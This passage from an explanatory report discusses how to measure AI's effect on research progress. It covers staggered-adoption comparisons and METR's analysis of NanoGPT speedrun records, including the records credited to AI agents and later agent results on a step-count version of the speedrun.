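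Staggered adoption lets researchers compare firms that have agents with firms that don't, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of model improvements from those of changes in how people use the models. A firm's result a year after adoption reflects both a year of learning and a year of model updates. The date is again the adoption date plus the time since adoption. To isolate the effect of a model release, researchers would need two groups of firms that had used agents for equally long, one of which received the release later.

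### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests avoid the task-mix problem because the goal stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify all 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

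METR rated each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. The factors below multiply to a total speedup of about 31, apart from rounding.

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x |

Relatively shallow and moderate ideas produced a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5. One contestant gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released library. Contestants invented only one of the ideas behind the first 20 records, the Muon optimiser, but a third of those behind later records. Without this classification, someone looking at the falling times might have thought contestants were making many discoveries during a period when they were catching up with published research.

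The official history credits four of the records jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none newly invented. One agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR says these records are much like recent human ones, and four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. Nobody published how many attempts failed, how much the runs cost or how closely people directed them. The credits may also understate AI's role, because contestants who used ordinary coding assistants could have entered under their own names.

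Agents have since made more progress. Prime Intellect reports that Claude Fable 5 cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726 on a version of the speedrun that counts steps instead of minutes. This closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Results like these are better evidence of the models' abilities than the credits in the official history, because each model has the same goal and starting point. But a newer model's training data may include more of the winning ideas. METR suggests starting agents from the latest record, which prevents them from copying later entries but not from using ideas in published research.
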